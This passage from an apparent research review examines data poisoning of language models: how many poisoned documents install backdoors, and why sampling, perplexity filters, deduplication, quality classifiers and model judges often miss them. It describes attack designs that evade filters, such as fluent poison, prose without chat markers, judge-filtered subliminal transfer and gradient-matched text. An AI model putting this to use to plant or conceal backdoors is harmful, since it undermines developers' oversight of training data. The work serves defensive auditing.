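Hu and colleagues also reduced the amount of poison for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string. With about 500,000 poisoned documents, the training run used for this comparison had a Pass@32 of 20.0% and a Pass@1 of 3.96%. With 50,000 documents, these figures were 0.8% and 0.04%, and with 2,500 they were 1.4% and 0.07%.

The 1.4% is about 14 prompts out of 1,000, compared with none when the trigger was absent. This is some evidence that a trace of the backdoor survived, but the attack hardly ever worked. There is also no reason to think that 2,500 documents work better than 50,000, since each result comes from one training run and the researchers attribute the reversal to noise. At the full 0.1%, three runs that differed only in their random seed gave Pass@32 figures from 3.8% to 20.0%.

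Like Zhang and colleagues' runs, these runs can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the corpus, because every model in the main experiment saw the same 100 billion tokens. A share of 0.01% always meant 50,000 documents, and 0.0005% always meant 2,500.

In a few additional runs, Hu and colleagues varied the size of the corpus to give each model about the usual ratio of text to parameters. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, Pass@32 was 0.6% for the smallest model on 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for the middle one on 40 billion and 0.8% for the largest on 100 billion. The smallest corpus should have produced the strongest backdoor if the share of poison decided the outcome, and the results should have been similar if only the count mattered. The results fit neither pattern, but model size also changed, and each setup was run only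 once.

The middle model's result also shows how unreliable single runs are here. It was higher than the results of all three runs where a model of the same size received about ten times as many poisoned documents.

### Harder behaviours and larger counts

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the objection that the 250-document result may not apply to agents, because producing gibberish is much simpler than behaviour such as stealing data. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data.

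The agent experiment supports the objection. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five combinations of model and trigger, and the finished agents never produced the command. One of these combinations, the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary string, had reached 92.7% with about 500,000 documents. They did not test any amount in between for that combination, so the number needed for a strong attack could lie almost anywhere between 250 and about 500,000.

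Differences in document length make the comparison with the gibberish experiment less direct. Hu and colleagues' documents are about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contain about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the total in the gibberish experiment's 250 documents. Their runs with 2,500 documents had slightly more poisoned tokens than that experiment, yet Pass@32 never exceeded 1.4%. But these agents had also gone through post-training, and nobody knows whether they failed to learn the behaviour or lost it later.

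The number of poisoned examples needed also varies widely across fine-tuning experiments. In one of Souly and colleagues' runs, 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 made Llama comply with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues trained an agent to add a hidden harmful action to its normal work, and counted the backdoor as installed if the agent took that action on at least 90% of triggered requests. Runs commonly met this threshold only with about 1,000 or more poisoned examples. Near that point, four runs with the same amounts of data had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

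Pallakonda and colleagues also found an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples an attacker can use and stay hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models showed the behaviour on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority.

The backdoors that Clarke and colleagues strengthened with clean data are a partial exception to the constant count. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the same model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for one included a trigger name. This data alone did not make the model answer in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists requested under other names or none, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the trigger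 name. Training longer on the original 5,000 lists had no such effect.

In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues planted a 19th-century style of speech using outdated bird names. With 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, one model used the style in 77% of its answers to triggered prompts. With 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same total size, it did so in only 8%. So the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, but that number depended partly on the amount of similar clean data.

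Adding unrelated instructions weakened the German backdoor. Clean data can therefore help or hinder an attack, depending on how closely it resembles the poisoned examples, and testing a suspicious set of examples without the clean data can underestimate its effect.

The general finding about dilution therefore holds up better than the specific number. A successful attack can take anywhere from dozens of poisoned examples to possibly hundreds of thousands of documents, depending on the behaviour, the stage of training and the attack design.

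### Larger models and longer training

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also notes that Souly and colleagues' largest model is much smaller than frontier models, the most capable systems of the day. Many frontier models are mixtures of experts, in which only some of the parameters process each token. All the models that Souly and colleagues pretrained from scratch were dense, meaning that every parameter processes every token.

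The difference in training data is just as large. Souly and colleagues trained their models on 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, and none on more than 260 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5.93 trillion tokens, the size of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, would see about 850 tokens per parameter and about 23 times as much text as the largest experiment used. If dilution begins to matter only after very long training, Souly and colleagues could not have seen the effect.

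Some evidence points against such a late effect. In the fine-tuning experiments, increasing the clean data a hundredfold did not much change the number of poisoned examples needed. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack also worked in a model trained on about 165 tokens per parameter, though they did not vary the size of the corpus.

Greater size may itself help the attacker, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs. But all three of their models trained on the same amount of text, so the smallest had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest had 25. This difference could explain part of the apparent effect of size. Frontier models can have both more parameters and more tokens per parameter, a combination Hu and colleagues did not test.

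*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives limited theoretical support to the idea that dilution protects large models less than expected. It analyses a single artificial neuron that sorts random points into two classes. The attacker takes a fraction π of the points in one class, shifts them by a distance α in a chosen direction, and gives them the wrong label. The direction is the trigger and α is its strength.

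If the neuron is purely linear, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate grows as π^(−1/2) when the poisoned fraction π becomes small. If the neuron can also learn a feature, which lets it detect the trigger more directly, the strength grows only as π^(−1/4). Cutting the poisoned fraction to a hundredth would then require a trigger about 3.2 times as strong, instead of 10 times. Small neural networks trained on image datasets also needed weaker triggers when they could learn features.

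Seddik and Seddik consider this consistent with a near-constant poison count, but they do not derive one. They solve the model for unlimited data, where poison can be measured only as a fraction. For a trigger of fixed strength, success still depends on πα⁴, so dilution weakens the attack. It is also unclear what trigger strength would mean for a phrase in a text. The theory can help explain why dilution protects a model less than a simple linear analysis predicts, but not why dilution made almost no difference in the language-model experiments.

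### Documents and exposures

In the gibberish experiment, 250 poisoned documents also meant 250 exposures, because the models trained on each document once. The two numbers differ when a developer repeats favoured pages. If each page appeared seven times, the maximum in the Olmo 3 mix, 36 poisoned pages would produce about 250 exposures. If the attack depends on the number of exposures, an attacker who can place documents in a favoured source might need far fewer of them.

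Souly and colleagues' results on batches give some reason to expect this. Poison worked better when they spread it across more batches, and repeated copies of a page would normally land in different batches.

But repetition also removes variety. The 250 documents had different openings and gibberish, so the trigger was the main thing they had in common. A model trained on copies of one page might memorise the page without learning to react to the trigger elsewhere. Hu and colleagues varied their documents for this reason.

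Researchers could test whether repeated documents have the same effect as different ones by comparing 250 different documents shown once with 50 documents shown five times each. Souly and colleagues did not run this test. Until someone does, an auditor who knows how often the developer repeated each source should record exposures as well as documents.

### The smallest counts tested so far

The table lists the smallest amounts of poison with a reported effect. The figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different definitions of success and some tested only one amount.

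| Behaviour | Stage of poisoning | Smallest count shown to work | Survived post-training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining | 250 documents | Not tested |
| Gibberish after a trigger, in chats (Zhang and colleagues) | Pretraining | 1 million tokens, perhaps 2,500 to 5,000 chats | Yes |
| Repeating the prompt, or biased comparisons (Zhang and colleagues) | Pretraining | 100 million tokens, the only amount tested | Yes |
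| Compliance with harmful requests (Zhang and colleagues) | Pretraining | None; 100 million tokens failed | No |
| Switching to German, Pythia (Souly and colleagues) | Partway through pretraining | 4,096 passages in four fully poisoned batches; fewer when spread out | No; close to zero after simulated alignment |
| Running an attacker's command, ordinary string (Hu and colleagues) | Pretraining | About 500,000 documents; 2,500 failed in smaller models and 250 in all three | Yes; 92.7% Pass@32 in the largest model |
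| Running an attacker's command, rare string (Hu and colleagues) | Pretraining | 2,500 documents, in one run | Barely; 1.4% Pass@32 |
| Switching to German, GPT-3.5-turbo (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 examples; 20 at a high learning rate | Partly; below 30% after simulated alignment |
| Compliance with harmful requests, Llama (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 100 examples for 96% compliance | No; near zero after 100,000 clean examples |
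| Hidden extra action by an agent (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | About 750 examples; reliable installation common from about 1,000 | Not tested |

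## How much must be examined to find a fixed number of documents

How much text an auditor must examine depends on the number of poisoned documents, which varies from attack to attack. The calculations in this section therefore use one hypothetical corpus. It contains N = 10 billion documents, about as many as the Olmo 3 pool. K = 250 of them are poisoned, the number that worked in the gibberish experiment, so one document in 40 million is poisoned. The model trains on each document once.

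### Random samples

Suppose the auditor draws documents at random and reads them. Suppose also, generously, that the auditor recognises every poisoned document. A single random document is clean with probability 1 − K/N, and all n documents in a sample are clean with probability (1 − K/N)ⁿ. So

chance of at least one poisoned document = 1 − (1 − K/N)ⁿ ≈ 1 − exp(−nK/N).

The approximation is very close when K/N is small. For a 95% chance, exp(−nK/N) has to be 0.05, which means that nK/N is about 3 and

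n ≈ 3N/K.

In the example, n is 120 million documents. If reading each one takes a minute and a working year has 2,000 hours, reading them all takes about 1,000 person-years.

Now suppose that an attacker has to poison 0.1% of the documents, as researchers used to assume. K/N is then 0.001 whatever the size of the corpus, and the auditor needs to read about 3,000 documents, which takes about 50 hours. When the attacker needs a fixed number of documents instead, the auditor of a corpus ten times as large has to read ten times as many documents for the same chance of finding a poisoned one.

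| Documents in the sample | Chance of including poison if 250 in 10 billion are poisoned | Chance if 0.1% are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0025% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.0075% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.025% | 99.995% |
| 1 million | 2.5% | almost 100% |
| 120 million | 95% | almost 100% |

A sample of 10,000 documents would almost certainly expose an attack on 0.1% of the corpus, but it would include one of the 250 poisoned documents only once in 4,000 tries. If all 10,000 are clean, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the poisoning rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which in this corpus still allows for up to 3 million poisoned documents.

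Sampling still works well for measuring anything that makes up a noticeable share of a corpus. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) describes an audit that used the frequency of telltale tokens to estimate how much adult content, gambling promotion and similar pollution eleven corpora contained. With a sample of 0.25%, the audit ran 148 times faster and its estimates stayed acceptably accurate. The estimated share of pollution ranged from 0.50% to 83% across the corpora.

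A 0.25% sample of the example corpus would contain 25 million documents and have a 46% chance of including at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. A single poisoned document would make no visible difference to statistics collected over 25 million documents.

### The price of reading everything

It isn't feasible for people to read 10 billion documents, which would take about 83,000 person-years at a minute each. Language models can read that many, and the price is now low.

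If the documents average 1,500 tokens, which is close to the average in the Olmo 3 training mix, the corpus has 15 trillion tokens. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens for gpt-6-luna, the cheapest of its current flagship models. Batch jobs are half price, according to OpenAI's *Pricing*, so the rate falls to $0.05. At that rate, gpt-6-luna could read the whole corpus for $750,000. The larger gpt-6-sol would cost $15 million, and gpt-6-astra, the most expensive of the three, $75 million.

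Adding 200 tokens of instructions and a five-token reply for each document raises the total for gpt-6-luna to about $860,000. An auditor could save on instructions by submitting many documents together, but the model might then miss more of the poisoned ones. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model searching for planted errors did reasonably well with 1 to 10 documents at a time and very badly with 48. The model had to fetch the documents from web addresses, so failed downloads may account for some of the drop.

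A developer with its own hardware can use a much smaller model. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), Essential AI used a model with 500 million parameters to label 23.6 billion web documents, or 24 trillion tokens, by subject, page type, complexity and quality. This took 512 graphics processors about a week, or roughly 90,000 processor-hours, which would cost $180,000 at an assumed $2 per hour. The model did not look for poison, which is harder than sorting pages by topic, but the project shows that a model can process an entire corpus of this size.

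Examining documents also takes little computing compared with training. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses a blocklist of terms to select which documents go to a more compute-intensive classifier. Even the most thorough version added less than 1% to the computing used for training.

An auditor can have a model read all 10 billion documents instead of relying on a sample, but even a very low error rate will then produce a great many mistakes.

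### False alarms

A check that catches 90% of poisoned documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones (its false-positive rate) would flag 225 of the 250 poisoned documents and about 10 million clean ones. Only about one in 44,000 flagged documents would be poisoned. Both rates are assumptions, and the next section covers how real filters perform.

In general, with recall r and false-positive rate f,

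share of flags that are right = rK / (rK + f(N − K)).

Clean documents outnumber poisoned ones by 40 million to one, so false flags will far outnumber true ones unless f, the fraction of clean documents wrongly flagged, is extremely small. For half of the flags to be right, f has to be about rK/N, where r is the fraction of poisoned documents that are flagged, K is the number of poisoned documents, and N is the total number of documents. Here, rK/N is 2.25 in 100 million.

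| False-positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Share of flags that are right, at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 million | 1 in 444,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 1 in 44,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 1 in 4,400 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 1 in 45 |
| 2.25 in 100 million | 225 | 1 in 2 |

An auditor would also struggle to prove that a check was this accurate. To show with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate was below 2.25 in 100 million, they would have to run it on about 133 million clean documents without a false alarm. They would need to know beforehand that those documents were clean, which is what the check is meant to determine.

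Flagging still helps greatly. Poison is about 900 times as common among the flagged documents as in the corpus, because the check is 900 times as likely to flag a poisoned document as a clean one. An auditor who reads flagged documents in random order must read about 133,000 for a 95% chance of finding poison, compared with 120 million from the whole corpus. Reading the flagged documents at a minute each would take a little over one person-year. Once auditors find one poisoned document and work out its trigger, they can search the corpus for the same string. This would uncover the rest of an attack like the one in the gibberish experiment, where every poisoned document contained the same trigger.

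At a minute each, reading all 10 million flagged documents would take about 83 person-years, and a minute may be too little. In one trial in *When Auditors Fabricate*, the model received a single document and reported six errors, none of which the researchers had planted. They could not say whether the model had invented these errors or found real ones already in the document, because telling the difference required an expert in the subject. Someone reviewing possible poison would often face the same problem, since a page with an odd string may be an attack, a formatting accident or a joke.

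A second model can do part of this work. Sending the 10 million flagged documents to gpt-6-astra at the batch rate would cost about $75,000, not counting the cost of the instructions and answers. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 10,000 clean documents and 203 poisoned ones would remain. A third check under the same assumptions would leave about 10 clean documents and 182 poisoned ones.

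The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the stages make independent errors. Almost any check would flag a page of garbled characters, so a second check may repeat many of the first one's mistakes. Each stage also misses some poisoned documents, and later stages can't recover them. In a design like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, a poisoned document that contains nothing on the blocklist would never reach the classifier.

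### Removing enough to make an attack fail

A developer can also skip the review and delete everything the check flags. The attack then fails if too few poisoned documents are left. In the gibberish experiment, 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. If 100 survivors are harmless, the check has to leave fewer than that, so (1 − r)K must be below 100, or

r > 1 − 100/K.

Recall has to exceed 60% for 250 planted documents, 90% for 1,000, and 99% for 10,000. The table also gives the recall required if only 10 planted documents could remain without causing harm, a figure chosen for illustration.

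| Poisoned documents planted | Recall needed if 100 survivors are harmless | Recall needed if 10 survivors are harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.99% |

The attacker chooses how many documents to poison. A check with 90% recall misses one poisoned document in ten, so an attacker who wants 250 to survive has to plant 2,500. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), an attacker who wants n documents in the corpus has to plant about n/p, where p is the probability that each planted document ends up there. A filter lowers p, so the attacker has to plant more documents, perhaps more than someone editing pages by hand can manage. An attacker who posts automatically may be able to make up the difference.

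Recall also depends on the attack. A check might catch 90% of the poisoned documents in a varied test set by catching every document of nine designs and none of the tenth. If an attacker uses the tenth design for all 250 documents, the check misses them all. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can run publicly released filters on their own text before posting it, which would help them find such a design. But Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then adapt the inspection of both the data and the trained model. A developer who keeps a filter secret, or applies a new one to old data, makes it harder for an attacker to prepare.

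The finding that 100 surviving poisoned documents are harmless comes from one behaviour, one design and models of up to 13 billion parameters. The number for other attacks is unknown. Hu and colleagues used a rare string to make an agent run a command. Their main runs used about 500,000 poisoned documents, but they still saw a faint effect in a single run with 2,500. A filter would need 99.5% recall to cut 500,000 documents to 2,500, and even then a trace of the backdoor might survive. They conclude that filters need "near-perfect recall".

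Repetition could raise the required recall further. If a developer trains on favoured pages seven times, and repeated copies count as much as different documents, about 14 documents are enough for 100 exposures. The check would then need to find about 94% of 250 planted documents instead of 60%.

### Discarding and certifying

A developer may check a corpus to discard suspicious text, so that an attack is less likely to work, or to certify that the corpus contains no attack. The same check can serve both purposes, but it must meet different requirements for each.

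Developers who discard flagged documents can tolerate false positives. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would remove 10 million clean documents from the example corpus, and a rate of 1% would remove 100 million. Developers already discard far more than that. Ettinger and colleagues left about 6 billion documents in the Olmo 3 pool out of the training mix.

Filters can discard documents on little evidence. To keep private information out of training data, a model's developers had one language model examine the first page of each scientific PDF and another examine the first 5,000 characters. Rules based on the answers then removed 4.9% of about 156 million documents. For this purpose, deleting a few million documents unnecessarily matters less than leaking bank statements. The same method would miss poison placed later in a document, since neither model read that far.

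Clean text may be worth more than these habits suggest. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri and Duchi (2026) trained models on scaled-down versions of Common Crawl, with and without quality filters, and increased the compute while holding the data fixed. With enough compute, the unfiltered data gave the best results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a milder form of this trend. In one collection of web pages, the best share to keep rose from the top 3% towards the top 10% as training budgets grew. In another, it rose faster, to a predicted 30% at the same large budget.

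These findings weaken the argument that discarded text is worthless, but they concern filters that remove most of the data. Losing 0.1% or even 1% at random would hardly matter by comparison. The loss would matter more if the false positives were mainly one kind of text. For example, a check for strange strings and commands might remove much of the writing on computer security, which would make the model less capable in that subject.

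An auditor can't certify a corpus as clean if 10 million flagged documents remain unresolved. Deleting them all isn't enough either, because the auditor still doesn't know whether any were poisoned or how many poisoned documents the check missed.

On the other hand, an auditor who only wants to know whether an attack exists can manage with very low recall. If a check catches each poisoned document independently with probability r, it catches at least one of K with probability

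1 − (1 − r)ᴷ.

If the corpus contains 250 poisoned documents, a check with a recall of 1.2% has a 95% chance of finding at least one. A random sample of 120 million documents covers 1.2% of the corpus, so on average it picks up 1.2% of both the poisoned and the clean documents. A better check achieves the same recall with far fewer clean documents to read.

An auditor who discards every flagged document needs a check with high recall but can accept false positives. Certifying a corpus as free of poison can work with low recall, as long as someone resolves every flag correctly. If a check really had 90% recall against a given attack design and a full review of its flags found no poison, the auditor could be practically certain that nobody had planted 250 documents of that design. This would not rule out poison of a design that the check can't recognise.

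## What reading or filtering the text can detect

The calculations above assumed a check with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. Tests of real filters on poisoned data have found recall anywhere from 0% to 100%, and it seems to depend more on how the attacker wrote the poison than on which filter the defender ran. Most of these tests used fine-tuning datasets, in which poison makes up a far larger share than 250 documents do in a pretraining corpus.

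### Odd text

A perplexity filter removes the documents with the highest perplexity. The gibberish documents from the 2025 experiments should be easy to catch this way. Suppose a typical one has 130 tokens of prose with a perplexity of 20, followed by 1,550 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 1,000. The whole document then has a perplexity of about 740, by the formula given earlier.

An attacker could lower the score by adding more prose. With about 5,100 tokens of prose, a document containing the same gibberish would have a perplexity of 50. The defender could counter this padding by scoring short stretches of text instead of whole documents. But this would raise the false-positive rate, because harmless web pages also contain improbable stretches, such as tables, serial numbers and badly extracted menus.

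Nobody seems to have published a test of standard curation filters on the gibberish documents themselves, but Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) report a result for similar text in *Winter Soldier*. Their poison reads as a jumble of unrelated words and word fragments, and an NVIDIA quality classifier rated every piece of it as low quality. They write that a perplexity filter would remove it too. The perplexity they give is only 8.6, which would be low even for good prose, so the figure is probably a logarithm, which would make the actual perplexity around 5,400.

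### Repeated strings and near-copies

Developers already remove near-copies from their corpora, usually by breaking each document into short overlapping sequences and comparing the sets. If A and B are the sets for two documents, their similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. A developer might remove one of the two if J is above 80%. A gibberish document of 1,680 tokens has 1,676 sequences of five tokens. If the trigger were ten tokens long, two such documents would share only the six sequences inside it, and J would be about 0.2%. Deduplication would therefore leave all 250 documents in the corpus, because each has its own opening and its own gibberish.

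Counting words works better when the trigger is a rare string. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that flags examples containing words that are unusually common in a suspect dataset compared with a reference dataset. On a backdoor dataset from earlier research, whose trigger was a made-up word, the filter caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones.

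That was a fine-tuning dataset. A web corpus has many strings that occur a few hundred times and appear in no reference text, including usernames, product codes and the names of small businesses. A word count would list the trigger with all of them, and someone would still have to work out which entry was an attack.

### Quality filters

Quality filters are meant to screen out text that is bad to train on, whether or not an attacker wrote it. Graf and colleagues tested how well these filters remove poison that an attacker leaves in the comment sections of web pages. They took pages from Common Crawl and replaced real comments with poisoned question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. After extracting the text, they applied the filters the Allen Institute for AI used for Olmo 3.

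Rules about length, symbols and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages with poisoned comments. The English-language filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of the rest, so 5.5% of the poisoned pages survived. With their natural comments, only 7.2% of the pages survived. As a test for poison, the pipeline had a recall of 94.5% and a false-positive rate of 92.8%.

The filters make the attacker's work harder, since only about one in 18 poisoned pages survives them. But they barely distinguish poison from ordinary comments, probably in part because they score the whole page, and a 37-word comment changes a long article's score very little. This would also explain why survival did not rise significantly when Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters.

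These poisoned comments were fluent English, so the result doesn't show how many pages of gibberish would have survived. The classifier result from Bouaziz and colleagues suggests that few would have.

### Poison that is more fluent than clean text

Perplexity filters depend on poison being less natural than the text around it. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, found the opposite. In their BenchDoor attack, someone publishes data that improves a model's score on a benchmark, which gives developers a reason to train on it. Some of the examples implant a backdoor.

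The researchers fine-tuned two models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 4 billion, on three tasks. For multiple-choice exam questions, the trigger was how the answer options were labelled. For judging the mood of tweets, the trigger was any text about AI, which the model learned to call negative. For open-ended requests, the trigger was a harmless question about preventing self-harm or reducing the dangers of drug use, which the model learned to refuse. With 2% to 10% of the examples poisoned, the attack succeeded at least 82% of the time in every setting, though the researchers ran each setting only once.

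They then used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to score the poisoned inputs and an equal number of clean ones. They flagged the inputs with the highest scores, setting the threshold to flag at most 5% of the clean inputs.

| Task | Median perplexity of clean inputs | Median perplexity of poisoned inputs | Poison caught | Chance that a random poisoned input scores lower than a random clean one |
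|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 24.7 | 20.7 | 2.8% | 59% |
| Tweets | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0% | 90% |
| Open-ended requests | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0% | 92% |

The filter did worse than chance on all three tasks, since picking examples at random would have caught about 5% of the poison. Wu and colleagues also ranked examples by how poorly a model predicted their answers after two rounds of training on the poisoned data. This did even worse, because the model had learned the poisoned answers especially well. On the tweets and the requests, almost every poisoned example ranked below every clean one.

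Wu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering in the opposite direction might help, and on their own data it clearly would. Flagging the best-predicted answers would separate poison from clean examples almost perfectly on two tasks and very well on the third. Flagging the lowest perplexities would work fairly well on the tweets and the requests, but little better than chance on the exam questions.

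This may not carry over to a web corpus. The defender has to know beforehand whether the poisoned text will be unusually fluent or gibberish, since a filter for one would miss the other, and flagging both extremes roughly doubles the false positives. The right threshold also depends on the kind of text. A perplexity of 59 is low for a tweet, but more than half of the clean exam questions score lower. The web also contains many licence notices, famous quotations and cookie warnings, which are very predictable.

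Reversing the other filter is also difficult, because it requires a model that has already learned the backdoor. In the BenchDoor tests, the model trained on each example twice, and up to a tenth of the examples were poisoned. In pretraining, a model normally trains on each document once or a few times. Nobody has shown that its predictions on 250 poisoned documents would stand out from its predictions on 10 billion others.

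### Rules written as ordinary prose

In the agent experiment by Hu and colleagues, the most effective poisoned documents gave a filter less to detect than the example conversations used for comparison. The conversations contained the markers that chat models use to separate a user's turn from the assistant's, so a developer can search web text for those markers and remove the pages that contain them. The most effective documents had no such markers and read like a changelog, a forum answer or a manual page.

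Hu and colleagues conclude that the stronger design is also the stealthier one. Their main text bases this on the form of the documents and reports no filtering experiment. The argument is convincing for filters that look for chat markers or rare strings, especially when the trigger is an ordinary file path. But every document also contained the address in the attacker's command, and an address that appears in 500,000 documents on unrelated topics is a strong signal for any audit that counts addresses. The signal would be much weaker with a few hundred documents, since legitimate software guides also repeat installation commands.

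Graf and colleagues found that chat markers were also unnecessary for a simpler attack, in which planted comments favour one company over its competitor. They wrote the same kind of comment as a labelled chat, as a question and answer, and with no labels. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, all three versions moved a pretrained model of 1.3 billion parameters towards the favoured company by 18 to 19 percentage points. After fine-tuning on clean data, the effect fell to less than 3 points in every version, and to zero in the unlabelled one. Removing the labels therefore did not weaken the attack in pretraining, but it may have made the effect less likely to survive fine-tuning.

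### Asking a model to judge the text

A language model can look for things that no fixed rule describes, such as an instruction that makes no sense in context. Draganov and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.1-mini as the judge. In the basic version, the judge read 1,000 examples from the dataset, listed suspicious themes, and then removed every example that matched one. In the informed version, the researchers told the judge how the attack worked and what its target was.

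In the dataset with the made-up trigger word, the basic judge caught every poisoned example but also flagged 6% of the clean ones. It flagged 7.8% of the examples in a dataset with no poison. At that rate, it would flag 780 million documents in a corpus of 10 billion.

Its first step would also fail in such a corpus. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain no poison, so the judge would have no suspicious theme to list. The defender would have to ask about each document separately, without knowing what the attack looks like.

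Poisoned text is much easier to detect when the defender knows how the attack works. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two attacks in which innocent-looking answers to multiple-choice questions carry a code. A GPT-5 judge that had the codebook removed all 1,035 coded examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. A real defender wouldn't have the codebook, so this result shows only that the coded examples contained a detectable signal.

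### Poison with no readable sign

Some training data changes a model's behaviour even though no single example looks suspicious to a reader. Most of the evidence for this comes from fine-tuning.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues had a teacher model write training data for a student model. As Draganov and colleagues describe the work, a student could pick up a preference for owls from strings of random numbers. The effect depended on both models having the same origin, and it almost disappeared when the teacher was GPT-4o and the student was a Qwen model. An attacker who posts text on the web would therefore need a teacher closely related to the model a developer is about to train. The lists of numbers that taught Clarke and colleagues' model to answer in German also came from a copy of that model.

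In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on biographical facts that were individually harmless but together matched Hitler, and the model adopted a Hitler persona. In an inductive backdoor, the model uses the same kind of generalisation to infer the trigger or the behaviour from a pattern in the data, so an auditor can't find an example that shows the two together.

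This poison is hard to notice, but a defender can sometimes filter it out. Draganov and colleagues' informed judge removed all of the Hitler examples and all of another of Betley and colleagues' datasets, built around Israeli dishes. Comparing word counts with those in a clean version of the data caught all of the Hitler examples but none of the Israeli-dish ones. In both cases the defender knew what the poison was meant to do.

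*Phantom Transfer* describes an attack that survived filtering by both pattern matching and a language model. The teacher model receives a hidden instruction to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and then answers about 52,000 everyday requests as briefly as possible. The researchers delete every answer that matches one of about 100 patterns related to the target. They then have GPT-5.1-mini rate each remaining answer three times and delete any in which it detects even slight favour towards the target. What remains looks like a dataset for teaching short answers. In one example, the request is to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the answer is "59°".

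Students trained on this data still learned to favour the target, even when the teacher and student came from different model families. GPT-4.1 trained on data from Gemma 3 named the target in 33% to 80% of its answers, depending on the target, when asked for its favourite country, leader or religion. Students trained on data from a teacher without the hidden instruction almost never named it.

None of the filters caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, as the table shows. The last column gives the share of clean examples that the same type of filter flagged.

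| Filter | Poison | Share caught | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Made-up trigger word | 100% | 0% |
| Word counts, clean version for comparison | Hitler facts | 100% | 0% |
| Word counts, clean version for comparison | Israeli dishes | 0% | 0% |
| Basic judge | Made-up trigger word | 100% | 6% |
| Informed judge | Hitler facts | 100% | 0.07% |
| Informed judge | Israeli dishes | 100% | 0% |
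| Word counts | Phantom Transfer | 4.1% to 5.1% | 3.6% |
| Word counts, clean version for comparison | Phantom Transfer | 4.3% to 5.4% | Not reported |
| Basic judge | Phantom Transfer | 0.1% to 1.2% | 7.8% |
| Informed judge | Phantom Transfer | 1.4% to 5.8% | Not reported |

The basic judge flagged the poison less often than clean data, partly because the researchers had already used the same model to delete anything suspicious from the poison. Any attacker with access to a good judge can do the same. After the informed judge had filtered the data, GPT-4.1 still named the target in 22% to 66% of its answers.

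Draganov and colleagues also tested a defender with advance knowledge of the attacks. They trained a classifier on poisoned examples for the same four targets and kept only the text it labelled clean. The classifier was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among its five labels. GPT-4.1 Mini no longer favoured Stalin after training on the filtered data, but the other three attacks still worked.

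In a backdoored version, half of the 50,000 examples paired requests rephrased by a model that secretly admired Ronald Reagan with answers from a model that secretly admired Catholicism. Student models trained on the full set mentioned Catholicism more often when a prompt mentioned Reagan. Neither the informed judge nor a full paraphrase of the answers removed the backdoor.

The most important result for anyone auditing a web corpus may be that the share of poisoned examples decided the outcome, unlike in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. In a test with Gemma 3, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. If this holds more widely, clean text does protect against this kind of poison, and an attacker would need to poison an impossibly large part of a web corpus. But the test covered one model and one target, and the poisoned share was far above anything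 that could occur in pretraining. Draganov and colleagues thought the examples looked harmless, but they did not test human readers.

### A behaviour that never appears in the corpus

Bouaziz and colleagues poisoned pretraining data with text that is obviously strange, but neither the trigger nor the response appears anywhere in the training data. They intended the method to let dataset owners prove that somebody had trained a model on their data.

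The method relies on gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a piece of training text pushes the model's parameters. The researchers chose a secret prompt and a secret response, both random tokens, and calculated the gradient g_s that would result from training on them. They then searched for other text whose gradient g_p points the same way, by maximising

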